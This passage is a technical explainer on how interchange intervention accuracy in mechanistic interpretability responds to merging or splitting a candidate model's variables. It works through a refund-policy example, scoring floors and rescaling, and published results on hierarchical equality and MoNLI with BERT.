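# How merging or splitting high-level variables changes interchange intervention accuracy

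## What interchange intervention accuracy measures, and how a model's variables can be merged or split

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how closely a neural network's internal computation follows a proposed procedure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, calculate IIA by copying part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another. They then work out what the procedure would answer after the same exchange and count how often the network gives that answer.

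Whoever proposes the procedure decides how many parts it has. Suppose a network reads customer requests and answers whether each one meets a written policy with several clauses. One description has a single true-or-false internal quantity, "the request meets the policy". Another has a true-or-false quantity for every clause and combines them at the end. Both descriptions yield the right answer on every request, so ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish them. But they differ on what is inside the network, so researchers test them with different exchanges, and the same network may score differently under each. The difference in scores may reflect something about the network or only the counting, depending on definitions that vary from paper to paper.

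### Candidate models, alignments and swaps

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable that determines its value from the values of other variables. This definition comes from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a journal article that sets out the theory behind IIA. Input variables depend on no other variables, no variable depends on an output variable, and all other variables are intermediate. A neural network is also a causal model under this definition, with neurons as variables and mechanisms built from its weights. The candidate model is the small causal model that a researcher proposes as a description of the network. In the policy example, its intermediate variables are either one check variable ("the policy is satisfied") or several clause variables.

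A two-input conjunction is about the smallest case that shows how the test works. The candidate model has inputs P and Q, intermediate variables V1 and V2 that copy P and Q respectively, and an output that is true when V1 and V2 are both true. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare this model with a network that has two hidden neurons. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first neuron holds 0.45P + 0.05Q and the second holds 0.05P + 0.5Q. The network outputs true when their sum is more than 1. The sum exceeds 1 only when both inputs are true, where it is 1.05, so the network is right on all four inputs.

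An alignment assigns each variable of the candidate model a part of the network, called the variable's aligned site, and a rule for translating the site's states into values of the variable. Here, the first neuron is the site of V1 and the second neuron is the site of V2.

An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base but overwrites one aligned site with the state it has on the source, and makes the matching change in the candidate model. Suppose the base is false-true, the source is true-true, and the variable is V1. In the candidate model, V1 becomes true and V2 is already true, so the output is "true". In the network, the first neuron takes its source value of 0.5 and the second keeps its base value of 0.5. Their sum is exactly 1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the output is "false". The sum would have exceeded the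 threshold with the extra 0.05 that P contributes to the second neuron, but the intervention changed only the first. The network therefore does not represent V1 entirely at the site the alignment assigns to it.

### The score

For a variable V with aligned site A, and a set of n inputs, the score is

$$\mathrm{IIA}(V)=\frac{1}{n^{2}}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=N_{A\leftarrow A(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

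where b runs over bases and s over sources, C is the candidate model and N the network, each with the source's state or value written in. The bracket counts 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they do not. If base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap and the formula gives ordinary task accuracy. With realistic inputs nobody can run every pair, and researchers sample pairs at random.

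The conjunction network allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two variables, or 32 swaps in all. Six fail, which gives the 81.25% accuracy that Geiger and colleagues report. All six are among the eight swaps that should produce "true". In the two of those eight that succeed, the base and the source are the same input (own arithmetic from the published weights), so the network fails every time two different inputs should combine to produce "true". The other 24 swaps should produce "false", which this network outputs in nearly any state.

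A low score can also mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a different two-neuron network for conjunction. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of P and Q, and swapping single neurons gives wrong answers. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, swaps one coordinate of the rotated state and then undoes the rotation, every swap gives the right answer and the IIA is 100%.

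Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of that paper, finds such a rotation by gradient descent. The network and the candidate model stay fixed while DAS trains an orthogonal matrix, which sets the directions in activation space that serve as aligned sites. The loss penalizes differences between the network's output after a swap and the candidate model's. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, so a DAS score measures the best alignment the search found within those choices.

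### Three conventions under one name

In the 2025 article, Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one case of a general method for measuring approximate abstraction. The method combines a measure of similarity between two outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results. For IIA, the similarity measure is whether the outputs match, and the statistic is the average. IIA does not specify the distribution, which varies in practice.

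In the 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues swap one variable at a time. For each variable, they remove all other intermediate variables from the candidate model and average over pairs of one base input and one source input.

The formal definition in the DAS paper sets all variables at once, each from a separate source, and averages over every combination of base and sources. The network must therefore handle mixtures of values that no single input would produce. The paper's experiments are looser than this definition. To build examples for a candidate model with two variables, Geiger and colleagues chose at random between swapping both variables from two sources and swapping one variable from one source.

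*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule when using interchange interventions to find the inputs on which a candidate model holds. It counts a pair of inputs as correct only if the swap succeeds for every variable in the candidate model. For a later, finer analysis, it also requires success in both directions, from the first input to the second and back. It uses only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's ordinary mistakes do not count against the candidate model.

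The 2022 conjunction network scores 81.25% when variables are tested one at a time. It also scores 81.25% with separate sources, but only because the two sites make up the entire hidden layer, so replacing one neuron is the same as assembling the layer from two inputs. If every variable must pass, the same network scores 62.5%, because the six failures fall on six different pairs out of 16 (own arithmetic for the last two percentages).

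The gap widens with the number of variables. If three clause variables each score 90% when tested one at a time, all three pass on between 70% and 90% of pairs, or about 73% if their failures are independent (own arithmetic). A single check variable that scores 90% stays at 90% because no other variable has to pass with it. The difference between 73% and 90% therefore comes mostly from the number of variables, so it is little reason to prefer the check variable.

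Giving each variable its own source creates a different difficulty, because most of the possible tests then replace several variables at once. The 2025 article's example is a hierarchical equality task: given two pairs of shapes, the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The candidate model has one intermediate variable for each pair. With three shapes, the article counts 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. If a researcher samples uniformly from all of these, more than 97% of the tests replace both variables together (own arithmetic), so the score is weak evidence about either variable alone. A third variable with its own source would multiply the largest count by 81.

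In an appendix to the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues write that ranking candidate models by IIA shows which one better approximates the network. This is reasonable for models with the same variables and the same convention, but doubtful for models with different numbers of variables, even under the same convention. Each model is tested on its own set of swaps, and each set has its own floor, which is the score of an intervention that carries no relevant information.

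### Exact abstraction

The graded score is based on constructive abstraction, a relation that either holds or fails. A candidate model is a constructive abstraction of a network under an alignment if, for every intervention on whole aligned sites, the state the network settles into, translated into values of the candidate model's variables, matches the state the candidate model reaches after the translated intervention. A single exception breaks the relation, so even a network with an IIA of 99.9% would not satisfy it. The 2022 conjunction network does not satisfy it with neurons as sites.

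An IIA of 100% does not quite establish the exact relation, because IIA compares only the outputs, whereas the exact relation compares all the variables. Suppose a candidate model has clause variables that feed a check variable, which feeds the answer. A swap at a clause site might leave the check site in the wrong state while the network still reaches the right answer by some other path. This would violate the exact relation without lowering the usual score. A perfect score on sampled pairs also doesn't rule out failures on unsampled ones.

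Most work on IIA relies on constructive abstraction, but theorists have not settled on it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which of several related notions suits which situation. They propose a stronger version in which each individual mechanism of the high-level model must correspond to a specific part of the low-level model. Two models can agree on the effects of interventions without meeting this requirement.

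### Merging and splitting variables

Three operations lead from a detailed causal model to a coarser one.

- Marginalisation removes a variable and folds its work into the mechanisms that used it. Geiger and colleagues give a small network that finds the larger of two numbers, in which one hidden neuron holds their sum. With that neuron gone, the output mechanism adds the two numbers itself.
- A variable merge replaces several variables with one that records all their values. Three true-or-false clause variables become a single variable with eight values, and no information disappears.
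- A value merge treats several values of a variable as one. Of the eight combinations of clause values, seven contain at least one failure, and they can all become "not satisfied".

Merging values requires a justification that merging variables does not. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023), the preprint that grew into the journal article, allows a value merge only where the values play the same role in the rest of the model. In a network that only approves or refuses, the seven failing combinations play the same role. If the network also had to name the clause that failed, they would play different roles, and a check variable would be too coarse to describe the network. Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red raises the same issue in the philosophy of causation. Saying that crimson made the bird peck wrongly suggests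 that scarlet would not have.

A researcher can turn a clause-by-clause model into a check-variable model in two ways. The first is to merge the clause variables and then their values, so that the new variable's site is all the clause sites together. The second, which requires the detailed model to already contain a check variable further downstream, is to marginalise the clause variables away, so that the site is wherever the network stores the result of the check. The two resulting models look identical, but the swaps take place in different parts of the network.

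According to a theorem in the preprint, a high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a low-level model if and only if variable merge, value merge and marginalisation can produce it from the low-level model. The journal version replaces this equivalence with the weaker claim that every *alignment* breaks down into a marginalisation, a variable merge and a value merge, in that order. In the proof, which takes a few lines, marginalisation removes the neurons that belong to no site, variable merge turns each site into one variable, and value merge combines the states of a site that stand for the same value.

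The change of wording matters in practice because an alignment can be broken down in this way whether or not it is correct. The neuron-by-neuron alignment of the 2022 conjunction network can be, yet six of the 32 swaps fail under it. So the fact that a candidate model neatly simplifies the network's variables is not evidence that the network computes according to that model, and only interventions can provide such evidence.

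In the same network, merging V1 and V2 into one variable with four values, with both neurons as its site, raises the IIA from 81.25% to 100% (own arithmetic). Every swap now transplants the entire hidden layer, so the network gives the output it would have given on the source, and all 16 swaps succeed. The score rises because the merge drops the tests that had failed, those that take V1 from one input and V2 from another, and the coarser model does not cover such mixtures. A value merge of the three combinations that contain a "false" leaves the IIA at 100%, but the one remaining intermediate variable then just duplicates the answer, which makes the candidate model trivial.

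A split replaces one variable with several that jointly determine it. It is not one of the three operations, and it takes more than reversing a merge, because a value merge discards distinctions that the researcher then has to supply from elsewhere. For example, a variable that checks three clauses could be split into one variable per clause, or into one variable for whether the first two clauses hold and another for whether the third holds. Each proposed split is a new claim about the network and needs its own swaps.

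The preprint proves that each operation, where it is permissible, yields a constructive abstraction of the model it started from. So if a clause-by-clause model describes a network exactly, the check-variable model made by merging its variables does too. But the conjunction network shows that a coarser model can succeed without guaranteeing that the finer one will.

Even that rule fails for scores below 100%. Suppose the sites chosen for V1 and V2 had no influence on the network's output, so that no swap changed it. Swapped one at a time, each variable would score 75%, because the candidate model predicts no change for most of the swaps. Merged into one variable, they would score 62.5% (own arithmetic, with all four inputs equally frequent). Merging would therefore lower this alignment's score by 12.5 points, although it raised the working alignment's score by almost 19.

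## A refund policy with three clauses: one check variable against three clause variables

A shop refunds a purchase only if the customer bought the item within 30 days (clause A), the item is unopened (clause B) and it cost less than $200 (clause C). Each clause holds for half of all requests, independently of the other two, so the eight combinations of clause values are equally common and the shop approves one request in eight. This example is constructed, and all its figures are this report's own calculations.

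One candidate model of the policy has three clause variables. The other is shorter, with a single check variable that is copied to the output. If the shop can only approve or refuse a refund, the result of the check is the answer, so the one-variable model is trivial.

Two networks also follow the policy without error. The clause network has three hidden neurons, one per clause. Each holds 1 if its clause is true and 0 if not, and the network approves when their sum exceeds 2.5. The verdict network has one hidden neuron, which holds 1 when all three clauses are true and 0 otherwise, and the network approves when that neuron is 1. The two networks always give the same answer, so a researcher needs swaps to tell them apart.

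### A pass for three variables implies a pass for one

Suppose the three-variable model passes every multi-source test on some network. For any base and any three sources, the researcher copies the site of A from the first source, the site of B from the second and the site of C from the third, and the network approves exactly when each clause holds in the source its site was copied from. The base and the three sources can each be any of the eight possible inputs, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 tests that replace all three sites.

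If the check variable's site is the union of the three clause sites, swapping the check variable copies the whole union from one source. This is the same as swapping all three clauses from that source. Of the 4,096 tests, 64 have this form. In each of them, the network approves exactly when A, B and C all hold in that source, as the one-variable model predicts. The one-variable model therefore passes all its tests, and they don't need to be run separately.

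The previous section gave the same rule for constructive abstraction, but passing every multi-source test is a somewhat weaker condition. Swaps can test at most what Lorenz and Tull call interchange abstraction, which requires agreement only for states that the network itself produces on some input, with separate inputs setting separate groups of variables.

The implication depends on where the researcher looks for the check variable. Suppose the clause network also stores its verdict in two later neurons and approves the request if either is on. The three-variable model still passes at the clause sites. But if the researcher aligns the check variable with only one of the two later neurons, copying a refusal into an approved request has no effect, because the other neuron is still on. Seven of the 64 pairs fail this way, so the one-variable model scores 89.1% even though the network does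 compute the check.

The implication also holds only for a perfect three-variable score. The 64 single-source tests make up only 1.6% of the 4,096, so a three-variable score of 98% is little direct evidence about them. The two scores must be equal when each site carries only the value of its own clause. The network's answer then depends only on the base and the three values inserted from the sources. Because the clauses are independent, three separate sources supply each combination of values as often as a single source does. If the scores differ, some site carries information about more than its own clause. This was true of the conjunction network in the previous section, where each neuron held a trace of the other input.

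### The verdict network breaks the converse

The one-variable model passes all 64 tests on the verdict network, because copying the single hidden neuron from a source always produces the source's answer. The three-variable model can't be aligned with the network's hidden state, which doesn't keep the clause values separate.

A researcher could still align clause A with the verdict neuron and calculate a score, although the definition of an alignment should rule this out. Seven kinds of request leave the verdict neuron at 0. Clause A is true in three of them and false in the other four, so no rule can translate the neuron's state into a value of A. Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that their method of building such rules from inputs can fail in this way, and that the abstraction relation then fails too. But IIA compares only outputs, so a script that swaps states and counts matches will return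 a number whether or not the translation exists.

That number is 81.25%. After the swap, the network gives the source's answer, while the candidate model combines the source's value of A with the base's values of B and C. If A is false in the source, which happens half the time, both refuse. If A is true in the source, they agree when B and C hold together in both inputs (1/16 of the time) or fail to hold together in both (9/16), which makes 10/16 in all. So

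$$\mathrm{IIA}(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10}{16}=\tfrac{13}{16}=81.25\%.$$

The conjunction network also scored 81.25%, but its score was due to leakage between two separate neurons, whereas the network here has no neuron for clause A.

The verdict neuron fails as a site for clause A because copying its state from a source also brings over the source's B and C. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example of what such a site must do. A network adds three numbers x, y and z. Under the candidate model, it first computes x + y at a certain location. If the researcher copies that location's state from a source, the network should output the source's x + y plus the base's z. If it does so for every base-source pair, the location carries x + y and passes on nothing about z, even if its state correlates with z. Similarly, a site for clause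 A must transmit the source's value of A and leave B and C as they were in the base.

### What an intervention earns by changing nothing

To judge whether a score of 81.25% is a partial success, a researcher must compare it with the floor, which is the score a swap would get if it had no effect on the network. The floor equals the share of tests in which the candidate model predicts no change.

For a single clause, the prediction changes only if the other two clauses hold in the base, which happens a quarter of the time, and if base and source differ on the swapped clause, which happens half the time. The product is 1/8, so an intervention that does nothing scores 87.5%. With n clauses, the other n − 1 must all hold, and the floor is

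$$1-2^{-(n-1)}\cdot\tfrac12 = 1-2^{-n}.$$

For the check variable, the prediction changes when exactly one of the two inputs satisfies the policy. The base may satisfy it and the source not, or the other way round, and each has probability 1/8 × 7/8. Together they make 14/64, or 21.9%, which leaves a floor of 78.1%. In general it is

$$1-2\cdot 2^{-n}\,(1-2^{-n}).$$

When the researcher swaps in all three clause values from separate sources, the values are again three independent coin flips. They satisfy the policy one time in eight, as they do with a single random source, so the floor is again 78.1%.

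These are special cases of one formula. If a researcher swaps k of the n clauses from separate sources, the n − k clauses left alone must all hold in the base for the swap to matter, and the swapped group must go from all true to not all true or the reverse. The floor is

$$1-2\cdot 2^{-n}\,(1-2^{-k}),$$

which gives 81.25% for two of three clauses. Using separate sources therefore doesn't lower the floor by itself. The floor falls because more clauses change at once.

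The verdict network's 81.25% on clause A is thus 6.25 points below the floor, the score for doing nothing, so the swap makes more outputs wrong than it corrects. A researcher who didn't compare the score with the floor might report that the network represents clause A fairly well.

Adding clauses makes the problem worse. With ten clauses, an inert intervention scores 99.9% on one clause variable and 99.8% on the check variable. About one pair in a thousand tests a given clause variable, so a random sample of 1,000 pairs may well contain none.

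All these floors assume independent clauses. If A and B always agreed, the floor would be 62.5% for the check variable and 68.75% for three separate sources, so the two would no longer match. Correlated clauses also make it harder to identify the cause. An online post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model whose two inputs always agree and whose output depends on only one of them. A higher-level model that names the other input as the cause still meets the formal definition of an abstraction, but it makes a wrong prediction when the inputs differ.

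The refund shop can have the same problem. Suppose customers always return unopened items within 30 days and opened items later. A network that checks only the date and the price would answer every request correctly. If we aligned the packaging variable to the date neuron, a candidate model with variables for packaging and price would pass every one-at-a-time test on this network. A reply to the post proposes that such a model should include an explicit condition, here that A and B agree. The post's writer answers that this would correct the predictions but not the explanation. A test set in which the clauses vary independently avoids the dispute, if the researcher can construct one.

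### Informative pairs and the rescaled score

One way to deal with the floor is to measure accuracy only on informative pairs, where the candidate model predicts that the swap changes the output. Of the 64 ordered pairs, 8 are informative for each clause variable and 14 for the check variable. An inert intervention scores 0% on informative pairs, however many clauses there are.

Standard definitions of IIA do not treat these pairs differently. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, an example in which the answer should stay the same counts as much towards IIA as one in which it should flip.

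*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of how language models that also process images use spatial facts, shows why it is useful to score pairs where the answer should change separately from pairs where it should stay the same. Its experiment replaced one internal state at a time on 16 pairs of inputs, for 384 interventions in total. None produced the answer that the transplanted state should have produced, and thirteen changed the answer to something else. Interventions that so rarely change the answer would score very well on pairs where it should stay the same. In a control where an input received its own state back, the answer stayed the same in all 128 trials but was correct in only 112, so unchanged answers and correct answers also need to be counted separately.

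In the refund example, a researcher can build informative pairs for clause A by choosing a base that satisfies B and C and a source that differs from the base on A. There are eight such pairs. In four of them, A changes from false to true, so the answer should become "approve". In the other four, A changes from true to false, so the answer should become "refuse". The verdict network gets all four refusals right, since a source that fails clause A fails the policy. It gets only one of the four approvals right, the one whose source satisfies all three clauses. Its accuracy is therefore 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

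This is well above the 0% of an inert intervention, although the verdict neuron ranked below the inert intervention on the ordinary score. The rankings differ because informative pairs test only whether a swap changes the answer when it should. On the 56 pairs where clause A should make no difference, the verdict network changes its answer 9 times, and a researcher who reported only informative pairs would miss these errors.

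The rescaled score takes both kinds of error into account. It is the IIA minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor, so that 0 means no better than the floor and 1 means as good as the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100% and the do-nothing floor, it reduces to something easy to interpret:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\text{accuracy on informative pairs}-\frac{\text{number of unwanted changes}}{\text{number of informative pairs}}.$$

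For the verdict neuron on clause A, this is 5/8 − 9/8 = −0.5. The raw figures give the same result, (81.25 − 87.5) / (100 − 87.5) = −0.5.

Rescaling can change which variable scores higher. Suppose a researcher measures 90% for each clause variable and 85% for the check variable on an imperfect network. After rescaling, each clause variable scores 0.20 and the check variable scores 0.31.

But this reversal depends on the choice of floor. An intervention that breaks the network, so that it always refuses, also carries no relevant information. It scores 87.5% on both kinds of variable. That equals the do-nothing floor for a clause variable but is more than 9 points above the do-nothing floor for the check variable. With 87.5% as the floor, the check variable's 85% rescales to −0.20, and the clause variables again score higher.

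| Test | Share of informative tests | Score for changing nothing | Score for always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause | 12.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Two clauses, separate sources | 18.75% | 81.25% | 87.5% |
| Three clauses, separate sources | 21.9% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| Check variable | 21.9% | 78.1% | 87.5% |

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, uses two floors. The first is the accuracy of a dummy that always gives the most frequent answer, which in the refund example would mean always refusing. The second is the accuracy measured when random directions replace the ones the search learned. This second floor is higher for some candidate models than for others, because the interventions flip the answer at different rates.

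In this example, the most robust way to compare models with different numbers of variables is to report accuracy on informative and uninformative pairs side by side. For both the clause variables and the check variable, changing nothing scores 0% on informative pairs, and always refusing scores 50% because half of these pairs call for a refusal. Accuracy on uninformative pairs shows how often the swap changes something it shouldn't.

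Researchers usually set the ceiling at the network's task accuracy, because a swap cannot be expected to repair the network's own mistakes. This ceiling is nearly exact for the check variable. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines swaps at the readout, the end of the computation, where replacing the whole state gives the network's own accuracy on the source inputs. Each model's median accuracy under whole-state swaps was between 93% and 97%. Directions that distributed alignment search learned with its usual training loss reached 96% to 100%. A rescaled score can therefore exceed 1. When it does, the learned directions are probably pushing the network towards the predicted answer harder than its own states would, so the high score is not evidence of an unusually good fit.

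### How errors add up across clauses

Li and colleagues require every variable to pass, which puts models with many variables at a disadvantage. If each of the three clause variables passes on 95% of pairs, and their failures are independent, all three pass on 0.95³ of pairs, or about 86%. With ten clauses, all ten would pass on about 60% of pairs. For all three clauses to pass on 95% of pairs, each would have to pass on about 98.3%.

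An intervention that does nothing still passes all three clause tests on 45 of the 64 pairs, or 70.3%, so a joint score of 86% is only about halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. Multiplying the three clause scores to get a joint score also assumes that the clauses fail independently, which may not hold. If a researcher aligns clause A with the verdict neuron, and B and C with neurons that do nothing, the three variables score 81.25%, 87.5% and 87.5%. The product is 62.2%, but all three pass on 67.2% of pairs, because some pairs fail for more than one clause.

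Errors accumulate much more slowly when the researcher replaces all three sites at once and checks only the final answer. Suppose each site delivers the wrong value 5% of the time. All three values are right in 86% of swaps, as before, but the network's answer is right in 96.4%. Once one clause fails, the shop refuses the refund regardless of the other two, so a wrong value elsewhere usually has no effect. Rescaled against the do-nothing floor of 78.1%, the 96.4% becomes 0.84.

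A policy that approves a refund only when every clause is met can therefore hide errors in individual clauses. If the shop instead reported how many clauses had failed, a single wrong clause value would always change the answer.

### When failed clauses lead to different outcomes

So far the check variable has been a legitimate simplification, because all seven ways of failing the policy led to a refusal. Now the shop changes its rule so that an employee passes a request to a manager if it fails only clause C, meaning the item is recent and unopened but cost $200 or more. The possible outputs are now "approve", "escalate" and "refuse".

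A check variable with two values can no longer predict the output. Its value "not satisfied" covers seven combinations, six that lead to refusal and one that leads to escalation. If the model always answers "refuse" for that value, it is wrong on one ordinary request in eight, before any swap takes place. On a network that follows the new rule, with the check variable aligned to all three clause sites together, its IIA cannot exceed 87.5%. All eight failures come from the same kind of source, the request that fails only on price. This clustering suggests that the model merges values it should keep separate, whereas leakage between sites, as in the conjunction network, would spread failures over several sources.

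If the output mechanism reads the clauses again whenever the two-valued check fails, the model answers every ordinary request correctly, but it can't predict the result of every interchange intervention. Suppose the base satisfies all three clauses and the researcher sets the check to "not satisfied". The base doesn't determine whether the answer should be "refuse" or "escalate", but the network will give one or the other depending on which failing request was the source.

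Geiger and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to two variables. X is 0 or 1, and Y is X + 2. If a value merge combines both values of X into one, the merged model loses the connection between X and Y. It then allows Y to be 2 or 3, although the original model settles on 2, and it is no longer a constructive abstraction of the original.

Researchers studying causality outside neural networks met this problem first. Their usual example is total cholesterol, the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on the heart unless we specify which of the two rises. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, a model can merge two values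 only if they have the same effects downstream. They add that researchers usually assume the condition without being able to verify it, and that any compression of data violates it if the lost detail matters downstream. The original refund policy meets the condition, but the policy with escalation does not.

Their own example has two insurers and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to claim approval with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. An analyst merges plans 1 and 2 because both are cheap. The effect of "choosing a cheap plan" is then ambiguous, because the approval probability could be 0.9 or 0.1.

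Xia and Bareinboim keep the merged value and make its effect probabilistic. In what they call a projected abstraction, setting the plan to "cheap" means drawing plan 1 or plan 2 at random, in the proportions in which the customer's insurer sells them. The first insurer sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so its cheap plans lead to approval with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second insurer sells them in the opposite proportions, so its probability is 0.26. The drawback is an extra dependence. The insurer affects a claim only through the plan in the detailed model, but in the merged model it also affects the claim directly, because knowing the insurer helps to tell which cheap plan the customer has.

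An earlier paper, *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024), also draws the detailed value at random. It describes the owners of two identical shops, each selling two products, who want to know how total sales affect revenue. One owner changes total sales while keeping the usual mix of products. The other uses advertising to change sales of the second product only. If the products cost $10 and $2 and their sales vary equally, the first owner finds that an additional sale brings in $6 on average, and the second finds $2 (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas). Both are right about their own intervention. Zhu and colleagues call the first owner's method the natural micro-realization, because it preserves the mix of detailed states that normally accompanies each total. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026)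 uses the same method for events that many different exact values can produce, such as a quantity exceeding a threshold.

Interchange interventions with random sources work like the first owner's method. A researcher who sets the check to "not satisfied" by copying from a random failing request draws each of the seven failing combinations as often as it occurs among failing requests. If all combinations are equally common, the network will escalate one time in seven. In a shop where A and B each hold for 90% of requests and C holds for half, it would escalate 68% of the time. The check variable's effect therefore depends on how common each combination is, even when the network and the policy are the same.

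A projected abstraction of the refund policy would predict these frequencies correctly but score lower on IIA than a cruder model. If all combinations are equally common, a model that answers "escalate" at random one time in seven when the check fails matches the network on 78.6% of swaps, while one that always answers "refuse" in that case matches on 87.5%. IIA measures whether the answer is right on each individual pair, so always guessing the most common answer scores higher than sampling answers at their true frequencies. A researcher who wants to keep a merged variable of this kind would have to compare distributions of outputs instead.

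The alternative is to choose a merge that the new policy permits. A check variable with three values, one for each outcome, would predict every output, but it would only duplicate the answer. A model with two variables falls between that and three clause variables. One variable is for whether the item is both recent and unopened, and the other is for the price. The shop refuses if the first is false, and otherwise approves or escalates according to the price. Clauses A and B can share a variable because the shop refuses whether one or both fail, but the price now needs its own. Swaps can test this model. If a network has separate sites for the two variables, it should escalate when a recent, unopened item under $200 receives the price state of an item over $200.

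## Equality and entailment tasks: testing whether one variable is really two

We know what each network in the refund example stores because we designed it, but a researcher studying a trained network doesn't know what it stores. If a check variable scores 100%, its site may hold either the result of the check or separate clause values that later layers combine. Geiger and colleagues faced this problem in the 2023 DAS paper. They compared one-variable and two-variable candidate models on two tasks, then searched inside the high-scoring sites for finer variables.

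### Comparing pairs of objects

The hierarchical equality task from the first section is to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z) for four objects w, x, y and z. Psychologists use versions of the task to test abstract thought, because it requires comparing two relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates have not.

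The network in the 2023 paper has three hidden layers of 16 neurons and receives each object as a list of four random numbers. A larger version has 32 neurons per layer. After training, the network answered every test example correctly, including examples with objects it had never received.

Geiger and colleagues tried three candidate models, all of which solve the task. One has a variable for w = x and another for y = z. The next keeps only the variable for w = x and leaves the comparison of y and z to the output mechanism, so it is the two-variable model with one variable marginalised away. The last has a single variable that copies w, and its output mechanism does everything else. With eight dimensions of the 16-neuron network for each variable, the IIAs were:

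| Candidate model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left relation only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Each figure is the best of three searches, measured on the same pairs that trained the search, so the scores are somewhat inflated. The floor, which is the score of an intervention that does nothing, doesn't distort the comparison as it did for the refund policy. In this task a change in either relation always flips the answer, so if each pair of objects matches half the time, the floor is 50% on all three models. This is my own calculation, and it assumes that a randomly drawn replacement for w never equals x.

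The two-variable model scored higher than the one-variable model, which seems odd, since the one-variable model requires less of the network. Both searches had to divide the same 16-dimensional layer into two halves of eight dimensions. The one-variable model is tested only by swapping the left relation, and the two-variable model's tests include such swaps. The division found by the two-variable search would therefore have scored at least 98% on the one-variable model, even if every error hidden by rounding had fallen on those swaps (own arithmetic, assuming that they made up at least a quarter of the two-variable tests). The one-variable search missed this alignment, perhaps because it had no swaps of the right relation to guide it. In the 32-neuron network, with 16 dimensions per variable, both models reached 99%.

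Alignments with individual neurons did much worse. The best blocks of adjacent neurons scored 60% for the two-variable model in the first layer. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned directions with the nearest single neurons, the score was 73%. They also ran DAS on untrained networks to check that it wasn't creating the relations. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

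Accuracy falls to 50% by the third layer, probably because the network has already combined the two relations into an answer, so neither can be swapped alone. This explanation holds only for rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same decline with rotations, but not with more flexible alignments.

### One word that entails another

The second task uses MoNLI, a dataset that Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis that differ in one word, and the network must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, because "taxi" entails "car". Negation reverses the answer, since people who are not playing sitars may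 still be playing instruments. In 2020, interventions matched this procedure of comparing the two words and reversing the answer under negation on only some subsets of the dataset.

For the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions per token, until it made no errors on the test examples. They searched only the state at the special token that opens the input, since the network classifies the pair from that token's final state. The two-variable candidate model records whether there is a negation and whether the premise word entails the hypothesis word. The smaller models record only the entailment between the words, or only the identity of one of the words. With 256 dimensions per variable, the IIAs were:

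| Candidate model | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Word entailment only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of one word | 88% | 96% | 88% |

This time the one-variable model scored at least as high as the two-variable model in every layer. The two-variable model must also pass swaps of the negation, which the one-variable model leaves untested. The baseline doesn't explain the gap, because changing either variable flips the answer and an intervention that does nothing again scores about 50% on both models (own calculation, with negation and entailment each present in half the examples). At layer 7, the most likely explanation is that the token doesn't yet hold the negation in a form that can be swapped separately, although the equality task showed that a search can lose ten points for reasons unrelated to the network.

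The paper's brute-force baseline for BERT is less reliable because all nine of its scores are identical to those for the equality network, which is probably a copying error. The other baseline, which uses the single neurons nearest to the learned directions, scored between 47% and 51%.

### Searching inside a site

The 100% score at layer 9 doesn't show whether the entailment site holds one fact, that the first word entails the second, or the two words themselves. In either case, swapping the whole site gives the network all the information it needs to produce the answer that the source's words require. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched the site again.

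1. They kept the rotation that had located the relation and froze it along with the network.
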